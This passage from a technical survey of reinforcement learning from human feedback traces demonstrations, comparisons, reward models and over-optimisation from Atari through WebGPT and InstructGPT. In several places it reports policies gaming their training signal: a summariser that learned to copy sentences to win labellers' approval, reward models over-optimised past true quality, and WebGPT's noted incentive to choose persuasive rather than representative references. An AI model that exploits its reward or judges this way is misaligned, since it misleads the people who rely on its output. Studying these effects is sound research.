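Bıyık and colleagues proved that, if a program chooses its questions by information gain, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information about the weights as asking the questions first.

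Demonstrations and answers enter the program's belief as factors in a product, so the same demonstration and answers give the same belief in either order. Order matters only because the program uses its current belief to choose each question. After a demonstration, it can ask about whatever the demonstration did not settle.

The proof splits the total information into two parts: what the demonstrations provide, and what the answers add to that. The first part is the same in both orders. The theorem therefore depends on this inequality about the second part:

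$$I(\omega;\, q_1^*, q_2^*, \ldots \mid b^0) \;\geq\; I(\omega;\, \tilde q_1, \tilde q_2, \ldots \mid b^0)$$

$I$ is the mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Starred answers are to questions chosen after the demonstrations, and answers with a tilde are to questions chosen before them. Both sides measure what the answers add to the belief $b^0$, which already includes the demonstrations.

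The inequality holds by definition for a single question, since the starred question has the highest information gain under $b^0$. It isn't guaranteed for a sequence, because the program picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general, and a greedy sequence can yield less information than some other sequence, including one chosen without the demonstrations.

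A greedy program, which picks the most informative question at each step, can learn less in total than it would from a different pair of questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine reward functions in a three-by-three grid remain equally likely after a demonstration, and that people answer every question without error. The program can ask whether the right function is in the top row, whether it is in the left column, or whether it is in either of the two. The "either" question splits the nine into five and four and gives 0.99 bits of information, while each of the others splits them into three and six and gives 0.92. The greedy program therefore asks the "either" question first. Its best second question adds only 0.54 bits on average, for a total of 1.53. The row and column questions together would have given 1.84.

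A program that asks its questions before the demonstration can end up with the better pair of questions. Suppose there were originally nine more candidates, spread over the grid in the same way, except that the answer to the "either" question is always yes for them. That question would then split the eighteen candidates into fourteen and four, which gives 0.76 bits, so the greedy program would ask about the row and then the column. If the demonstration later rules out the additional nine, this program has learned more than the one that saw the demonstration first. If it rules out the original nine instead, both programs ask about the row and column and do equally well, so the program that sees the demonstration first learns less on average.

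The example doesn't use DemPref's driving or reaching features, but nothing in the proof's key step excludes such a case. Bıyık and colleagues come close to this difficulty just after the proof, where they note that information gain offers no theoretical guarantee for greedy choice because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Adaptive submodularity would ensure that greedy choices, each made after seeing the previous answers, come provably close to the best plan. Even that would not be enough here, because another sequence could still do better. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık's 2022 doctoral dissertation, restates the theorem with the same inequality and repeats the remark about guarantees.

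A weaker theorem does hold. If the program could plan the best possible sequence, starting with demonstrations could never be worse, because every plan available without the demonstrations would still be available with them. The claim remains unproved for the greedy algorithm that people can actually run.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order of demonstrations and comparisons on four simulated tasks, with one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 runs per task. Starting with the demonstration gave consistently better estimates, but the differences were small, especially in Fetch. They used only one demonstration because more would have made the differences even smaller. Leaving out the demonstration worsened the estimates much more than using it later did, particularly during the early questions.

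### Ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues' Atari method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), combines demonstrations and comparisons differently. It learned from recordings of mediocre play that were ranked against one another, rather than following demonstrations with comparisons of the policy's behaviour.

The program takes recordings ranked from worst to best and repeatedly cuts a short clip from each of two recordings. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as preferred and fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. In most games it also takes the preferred clip from the same point in the game as the other clip or later, which favours a reward that rises with progress. No step imitates the demonstrator, so the recordings need to show only the screens, not the player's moves.

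According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage comes from ranking the demonstrations. Methods that learn a reward from unranked demonstrations usually look for one that makes the demonstrator nearly optimal, which ties the policy to the demonstrator's level. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, since it makes every demonstration optimal. A single pair of unequally ranked recordings rules that reward out, and a whole ranking shows which changes made play better, so the policy can take those changes further. In Q\*bert, the best recording scored 800 points and the policy scored over 32,000. It had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed. The result was partly luck, however, because the learned reward tracked the real score poorly in this game.

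In the main experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by game score. When they asked online workers to compare the recordings instead, the workers' majority choices agreed with the score on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The policy still beat the best recording in five of eight games. For simulated walking robots, the team also tried ranking the recordings by the order in which a learning program had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. This usually worked about as well as the true ranking.

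T-REX therefore needs demonstrations but doesn't need them to be good, and it has no imitation stage. The demonstrations must differ in quality, because a judge can't rank them if they are all equally good.

### Exploration in place of demonstrations

*PEBBLE* (2021) describes a method that needs no demonstrations. The policy first trains on an automatic reward for variety, which is the entropy of the situations $s$ it visits, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$. This entropy is high when the policy spreads its time over many different situations. People then compare clips, and the program alternates between fitting the reward model and training the policy. Each time the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all of the policy's stored experience so that the policy can keep learning from it.

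In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) present this as another answer to the problem that comparing clips of random behaviour teaches little. Ibarz and colleagues solved that problem with demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues regard as a poor general solution because suitable ones are often too expensive to obtain.

On this view, the first comparisons need varied behaviour, and demonstrations are only one way to get it. But demonstrations also provide competence, and the benchmark experiments did not test whether variety can replace that. Lee and colleagues gave the exploratory pretraining to both of the main methods they compared, and neither used demonstrations. To avoid difficulties with exploration, they also chose two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks with frequent rewards. These tasks are very different from Montezuma's Revenge,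 where demonstrations helped most. Both methods also often did badly when the simulated judges made mistakes, for instance on 10% of pairs.

### Agents in a virtual house

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) applied the whole training sequence, in the same order as for InstructGPT, to open-ended requests. Their agents moved around a simulated house, handled objects and answered questions.

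For the demonstrations, pairs of people played together in the house. One player set tasks, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub, and the other carried them out. The agents learned to imitate the second player. People then set tasks for these agents, and raters watched recordings of the sessions.

The raters did not compare two sessions. Two free-form sessions can involve different rooms, conversations and tasks, and Abramson and colleagues found such comparisons difficult. Raters instead marked moments within one session when the agent made progress or lost ground, about 14 marks per five-minute session. They produced about 5.1 million marks on some 365,000 sessions, including sessions between two people. The reward model treats each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same session:

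$$P(\text{later moment } t' \text{ preferred to } t) = \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big)$$

$U$ is the network's score for everything seen and said up to time $t$, written $x_{\le t}$. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in $U$. Over a session, these rewards add up to the final score minus the first one. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up an object and dropping it, provided each drop lowers the score by as much as the pick-up raised it.

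Demonstrations shaped both the policy and the reward model, which estimated what people wanted. Reinforcement learning started from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations, and the imitation loss stayed active afterwards, as it did in Atari. The reward model also started from the imitation-trained network and kept an imitation loss of its own, which Abramson and colleagues found helpful.

In live sessions, people judged the final agents successful 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human success rate in one passage and 92% in another. The agents also did better than agents trained only by imitation, including one with more than twice as many parameters, and finished tasks sooner.

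The clearest test of the preference stage was a task in which the agent had to place one object next to another. Imitation stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 updates, but adding reinforcement learning from that point roughly doubled the success rate. This shows that judgements can improve an agent after imitation stalls. The demonstration stage had no corresponding test. Every agent trained on the learned reward had first learned by imitation, so the experiment leaves open whether judgements alone would have been enough.

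To test whether programmed rewards could replace human judgement, Abramson and colleagues trained other agents on six tasks with scripted rewards. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from real sessions with people, presumably because they could not generalise to the variety of people's requests.

Abramson and colleagues describe their reward model as local because its scores are useful only for behaviour close to what people have already rated. To see whether fresh ratings would help, they ran two rounds of training on requests to build a tower. In each round they collected sessions, updated the reward model and trained a new agent. The agents improved in each round, and after the second they scored higher than people on that task.

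The agents improved less at answering questions than at moving and handling objects. They practised against recordings of people's instructions, which can't respond if an agent asks for clarification, and this known weakness of the training particularly affected conversation. Abramson and colleagues note that text has one advantage over the house. A language model can answer exactly the same prompt twice, so a judge can compare two complete attempts at the same task.

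## First tests on language models: continuation and summarisation

OpenAI's early experiments with human comparisons on language models mostly had no demonstration stage. In the main runs of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues took a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They were aiming at tasks that had no good set of demonstrations to imitate. Within about a year, several of the same researchers were fine-tuning on demonstrations first.

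### Style from comparisons alone

Two of the 2019 tasks concerned style. The policy read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more, aiming for a cheerful tone in one task and vivid physical description in the other. Labellers saw four continuations of the same passage and picked the best, so they had to read the passage only once to judge four answers. The reward model learned from these choices through an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four options:

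$$P(y_b \text{ is best} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Before the style tasks, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. This training used the same imitation loss as a demonstration stage, but nobody had chosen the books as examples of cheerful or descriptive writing, so it only adapted the model to book text. The KL penalty was part of the style tasks themselves, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

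After training on 5,000 human choices, the policy wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the untrained model's for 88% of passages in the cheerful task and 86% in the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices worked no better. Labellers also preferred the policy, by 77% to 23%, to one trained to score highly on an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews. Exploration was not an obstacle because the untrained model already wrote some cheerful continuations by chance.

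A programming error showed how much the penalty contributes. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. As a result, the policy was trained to produce the continuations that labellers liked least while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage before it. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

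### Summaries that copy

The team also trained GPT-2 to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts, which often include a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Both datasets come with human-written summaries that can serve as demonstrations, so the team could compare imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning. This comparison was in effect an early test of the whole recipe on text.

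The table compares the two policies trained on 60,000 human labels. ROUGE automatically scores a generated summary by counting how many of a reference summary's words and short phrases appear in it.

| Measure | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average ROUGE, Reddit | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Average ROUGE, news | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Sentences copied whole, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
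| Sentences copied whole, news | 98% | 30% |
| Preferred by labellers, Reddit | 80% | 20% |
| Preferred by labellers, news | 74% | 26% |
| Free of unsupported statements, Reddit | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Free of unsupported statements, news | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

On ROUGE, the best trained policy on both datasets was the one that learned from demonstrations and then from comparisons, while comparisons alone did worse than demonstrations alone. The labellers reversed this order and strongly preferred the policy trained on comparisons alone, which had never seen a reference summary, even though the policy trained on both had learned from the same number of labels and a far larger set of demonstrations.

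The policy trained without demonstrations had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier", which selectively copied whole sentences from the source. For example, it began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but almost never did so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The researchers don't attribute this to the reward model, because the untrained model skipped greetings too.

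### Why labellers liked the copies

The labellers' instructions told them to mark down statements that did not appear in the source, but did not mention copying. A sentence copied whole is nearly always true to the source, so when the untrained model copied, its summary was likely to win. Reinforcement learning then made copying more frequent. The policy that started from demonstrations had learned to paraphrase, but it swapped names and merged sentences that did not belong together, which labellers could fairly mark down.

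That explanation doesn't cover everything. Labellers also preferred the copying policy to the human-written reference summaries, on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked the simpler method of copying the source's first three sentences even more. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Checking whether a sentence is copied takes much less time than checking whether a paraphrase is accurate, so a labeller who mainly looked for copying could work quickly. Agreement rates support the researchers' conclusion. Two researchers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

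Neither measure is neutral between the two policies. ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summaries, which are the demonstrations, so it favours a policy that began by imitating them. It is also a poor guide to the quality of single summaries. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found that more than half of the summaries ROUGE scored as good were not. The labellers' judgments favour the other policy, because the people who judged the final summaries came from the same labelling company, and worked from the same instructions, as those whose choices had trained the reward model. Their approval shows that the policy had learned to satisfy them. The researchers themselves carried out only the accuracy check, which covered 30 texts per dataset, and a summary copied from the source is almost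 automatically accurate.

The experiment therefore does not clearly show whether a summariser needs demonstrations, but it does show that they changed what the policy learned to write. The reference summaries followed the standard that a summary should be in new words, which nobody had put into the labellers' instructions.

### Online and batch labelling

Some of the trouble came from how the team collected labels. In the online version, labellers judged the policy's latest output as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, they judged only the original model's output. The choice made no difference for style, but for summaries labellers preferred the online policy by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. This fits the Atari finding that a reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes. The evidence is noisy, though, since on Reddit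 the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000.

Online labelling also made quality hard to control. Answers had to come back quickly, and by the time the company identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. An error in any of the labelling, reward-modelling or policy-training programs also stopped the other two. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, freezing the reward model while the policy trains and collecting new labels only between rounds.

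### Trained labellers and a supervised start

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed that advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They also used larger, GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and began every run with the demonstration stage. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. As in InstructGPT, the later steps all built on the model trained on these summaries.

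Stiennon and colleagues say they went beyond imitation because the imitation loss does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. They give no similar argument for starting with supervised training, and they report no run without it.

The researchers put most of their effort into the labellers. New labellers practised on a shared set of summaries, for some of which they immediately learned what the researchers had chosen and why, and they stayed only if they were fast and accurate enough. Before seeing a post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. Labellers could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, and they were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. On a subset of comparisons between two summaries, where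 chance agreement is 50%, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large but trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. A larger policy also trained with comparisons did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Labellers gave its summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations and 23% for the posters' summaries.

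Part of this gain was length. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which cover more of a post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, with the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths as inputs. In symbols, the model has the form

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + c \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\Big)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the policies' quality scores, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths, and $c$ is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the preference that length can't explain. This lowered the policies' results against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, and the larger policy still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model.

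The copying was gone too. In summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, 46% of consecutive word pairs matched the post in order, slightly fewer than the 49% for the imitation-trained model. The supervised start may have helped, since it had also reduced copying in 2019, but the labellers, the models' size, the filtering of the data and the labelling schedule had all changed at the same time, and no experiment separates their effects.

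The 2020 results also partly justify the earlier labellers' preference for copied text. Trained labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues read the 20 cases, out of 143, with the largest gaps and found the preference reasonable. The reference summaries were bullet-point highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline. Thirteen of the 20 left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. On Reddit posts, however, trained labellers rated simple copying poorly, while the 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time. The shortcut therefore seems to have mattered most on Reddit, although filtering had also removed many of the worst reference summaries from the later dataset.

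The preference stage improved greatly on imitation of these particular demonstrations (61% against 43%), but that doesn't establish that comparisons are a better use of people's time. The comparisons took thousands of hours of trained, supervised work, while the demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had happened to write. A fair test would have been to pay the same labellers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, then train a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not afford it.

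### How far to optimise

Stiennon and colleagues also measured reward over-optimisation, which Ibarz and colleagues had seen with frozen reward models in games. They trained policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. As the policies moved away from the supervised model, their summaries improved at first and then got worse, though the reward model predicted continued improvement. For the policies that moved furthest, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

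Some of the reward models' errors were easy to find. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time. The reward models also sometimes favoured summaries that were just the post's title written twice, or that ended with a request for advice.

Tracing the curve in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model and treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

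They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold score of the starting policy to zero. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.72 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 7.39. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the model it started from. The formula can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

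Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The program generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. Its curve is a parabola:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers moves the policy only about 6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for $n$ = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so distances can't be compared between the two methods.

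Two kinds of error lie behind the curves. Suppose that the proxy's score $\hat X$ is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. An answer with proxy score $\hat x$ then has an expected true score of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \, \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true score, half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it cannot make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

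Larger proxy models and more comparisons both delayed the fall in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance at any size. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

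They also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, a second round would lift the score at the peak from 1.36 to 2.30. This is a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not an experimental result, and it must fail for very large $k$.

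*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the formula to algorithms that have no separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

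These curves suggest a reason to begin with demonstrations besides exploration. Training can move a policy only a limited distance before higher reward-model scores stop meaning better answers, so it helps to start close to good answers. This is an inference from the formula, because Gao and colleagues started every policy from InstructGPT's demonstrations and so could not compare different starts. Their setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition. That gap caused the copying of 2019, and a larger reward model would only have learned the labellers' shortcut more accurately.

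### What the papers credit to earlier work

The language papers don't trace the order of the recipe to the Atari experiments of 2018, though it looks directly inherited from them. Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues for the method of learning from comparisons. They mention Ibarz and colleagues, who had put demonstrations first, only among earlier work in "relatively simple simulated environments". Stiennon and colleagues likewise place both Atari papers in a related line of research, and say they followed the 2019 summarisation work and Böhm and colleagues.

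The KL penalty came from research on music and dialogue. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then improved it by reinforcement learning on rules of music theory. A penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network kept the tuned network close to what it had learned from real melodies. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) trained conversational systems on preferences inferred from people's conversations with those systems. Both OpenAI papers cite this work for the penalty.

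Training by imitation before reinforcement learning was already common in text generation. *Sequence Tutor* lists translation and dialogue systems from 2015 and 2016 that began with supervised training because reinforcement learning from scratch was difficult. Their rewards were automatic scores or hand-written rules. Böhm and colleagues also kept a supervised component, but they learned the reward from people's ratings. One part of their summariser picked sentences and was trained with reinforcement learning, while the other rephrased those sentences and learned only from reference summaries. In a small test on 20 articles, readers preferred this system's summary for 75% of the articles, and that of the same system trained with ROUGE as its reward for 15%.

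Stiennon and colleagues describe their initial supervised training as the usual way to adapt a pretrained model to a task, and cite no experiment to support it. The Atari work may still have influenced them in ways the citations don't show. Dario Amodei co-wrote both Atari papers and both OpenAI summarisation papers, and Geoffrey Irving worked on the 2018 Atari paper and the 2019 language paper. In 2022, Gao and colleagues cited the two Atari papers together as the source of RLHF. On the written record, though, the reward model comes from work on Atari and simulated robots, and the practice of training on demonstrations first comes from language processing.

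## From one task to general instructions: WebGPT and InstructGPT

The summarisation project could use existing demonstrations because Reddit users had already summarised their own posts. There were no ready-made demonstrations for an assistant that takes any request, so OpenAI paid people to produce them for its next two projects. WebGPT answers questions using a web browser, and InstructGPT takes whatever request a user writes.

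### Demonstrations of browsing

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-based web browser to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model receives the question, the text around the cursor on the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replies with one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. A program carries out the command and describes the new state. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the passages it quoted, which serve as its references.

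A pretrained model fails at the first step because it doesn't know the format of the commands. The program ignores any other text and skips the answer if the model has quoted nothing, so a judge would have no answers to compare. In this respect, the task is closer to Montezuma's Revenge than to summarisation, where GPT-2 could already produce an attempt. But the obstacle is partly the format, and Nakano and colleagues don't report trying to explain the commands in a prompt. A much smaller set of demonstrations might have been enough to start collecting comparisons.

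They collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using the same browser, and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of the models' answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. The gap had been far wider in Atari, where a comparison took a few seconds, but WebGPT judges had to weigh two paragraph-length answers and their references. The full procedure also included rating how trustworthy the sources were and marking how well they supported each claim, but for most of the project judges had to complete these steps only 10% of the time. The researchers used only the final verdict in training.

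The references kept the judges' task manageable, since judges checked whether a reliable reference supported each claim or the claim was common knowledge, instead of researching the facts themselves. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives a model an incentive to pick references that judges will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence.

### Best-of-n selection

After the demonstration stage, Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL penalty, as in the summarisation work, and for best-of-$n$ selection, also called rejection sampling. In best-of-$n$ selection, the imitation-trained model browsed afresh for each of its $n$ answers, and the program returned the one the reward model scored highest.

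Selecting from $n$ attempts multiplies the computation for every answer by $n$. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being excellent, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one excellent answer ($1 - 0.95^{64}$). The reward model still has to score an excellent answer highest, and selection can't return an answer that the imitation-trained model never generates.

Evaluating this procedure directly is wasteful, since each test result uses up $n$ answers. Nakano and colleagues instead generated a larger number $N$ of answers, sorted them by reward-model score from worst, $S_1$, to best, $S_N$, and calculated the average result over every possible choice of $n$:

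$$w_n V(S_n) + \dots + w_N V(S_N), \qquad w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that $S_i$ is the best of $n$ answers drawn at random from the $N$. With four answers and $n = 2$, the weights on the second, third and fourth are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. $V$ is the score from a second reward model, fitted to different comparisons so that errors in the first would not inflate the estimate. The estimates matched people's preferences well for $n$ up to 64.

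With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the policy trained by reinforcement learning to those from the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over selecting the best of 64 answers alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection succeeded, which they did not test separately. Selection uses more computation per answer. The web is also unpredictable, so with 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model scores the results with hindsight. Most of the reward model's training data came from imitation-trained models and from selection, which may have left it with more errors for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. The reinforcement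 learning run moved the policy about 12 nats from its starting point, compared with about 3.2 for choosing the best of 64 (by the formula from the previous section), which is consistent with this account.

The best WebGPT model was therefore a policy trained by imitation, with a reward model used to select among its answers. Comparisons improved the output without changing the policy.

### Comparisons against more demonstrations

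People preferred this model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit comparisons used new judges, who had only brief instructions and saw the model's answers without references. Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, since people would prefer a perfect imitator's answers only 50% of the time. They add that imitation alone might still exceed 50% if the trained model made fewer random errors than the demonstrators.

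A weak imitation baseline can easily make the preference stage look more effective than it is. In WebGPT, reinforcement learning initially had a larger lead over imitation. Tuning the imitation model's number of training passes and sampling temperature (which controls how randomly it picks each token) closed much of the gap.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of whether the judges should have spent their time on demonstrations instead, a question the summarisation work left open. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the imitation-trained model's reward score by about 0.13. The 16,000 training comparisons took roughly 2,700 hours, enough time to produce some 10,700 more demonstrations, which would have made the demonstration set 2.7 times as large. If the trend held, the score would have risen by 0.19, which corresponds to a 55% preference over the original model. That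 is well short of the 68% from selection but close to the 58% from reinforcement learning. The estimate extends the trend beyond the data that produced it, and selection used 64 times as much computation per answer. Even so, it suggests that comparisons were a better use of the judges' time mainly when they were used for selection.

### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would follow the instructions customers sent through OpenAI's API, which lets outside users and programs run the company's models. But customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it didn't reliably follow them, so labellers wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others were based on the uses customers had described when applying for access.

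OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations for these prompts alone and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers then began sending it instructions through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they wrote. So besides its role in the formulas, the demonstration stage produced a model good enough that people's use of it showed what they wanted to ask. Of the requests in the comparison data, 46% were for generated text such as stories or advertisements, 12% were open questions and 11% were brainstorming. At least 96% of the text was in English.

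Three datasets came out of this. The table counts training prompts.

| Dataset | What labellers supplied | Written by labellers | From customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Comparisons | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The first total overstates the variety of the demonstrations, because the researchers often built several training examples from one labeller's instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples to it. The answers were also short. Half of the answers to labeller-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

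About 40 contractors did the labelling. The researchers chose them based on how closely their flagging of sensitive text and ranking of answers matched the researchers' own, how well they answered sensitive prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

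Two ready-made alternatives were FLAN and T0, collections of public language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and both models did worse than the one trained on about 13,000 commissioned demonstrations. Public datasets tend to cover tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

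### Choosing the supervised model

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after the first epoch and then rose, which normally means that a model is memorising its training data and that training should stop. But reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with more epochs, so they chose the final version by reward-model score.

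A likely explanation is that the imitation loss measures the probability the model assigns to one person's exact wording. When a model has grown overconfident, its loss rises sharply on words to which it gave low probability, even if the answers it writes are better than before. The choice also affects how to read the results, because the supervised model serves as the baseline for training on demonstrations alone, yet its developers used comparisons to select it. Nakano and colleagues did the same with WebGPT.

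### Rankings and the reward model

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on the same answer many times in one pass over the data and overfitted. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging the loss over them, so that a ranking of nine has no more weight than a ranking of four. This also requires running the model only once per answer, or 9 times for a ranking of nine, instead of 72 times for separate pairs. The researchers dropped ties and shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

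InstructGPT used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable, and using one would have required much more compute during reinforcement learning. The main text of the paper describes the reward model as a modified copy of the supervised model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model gave similar results, so training the reward model did not depend on the demonstrations.

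### Reinforcement learning with pretraining text

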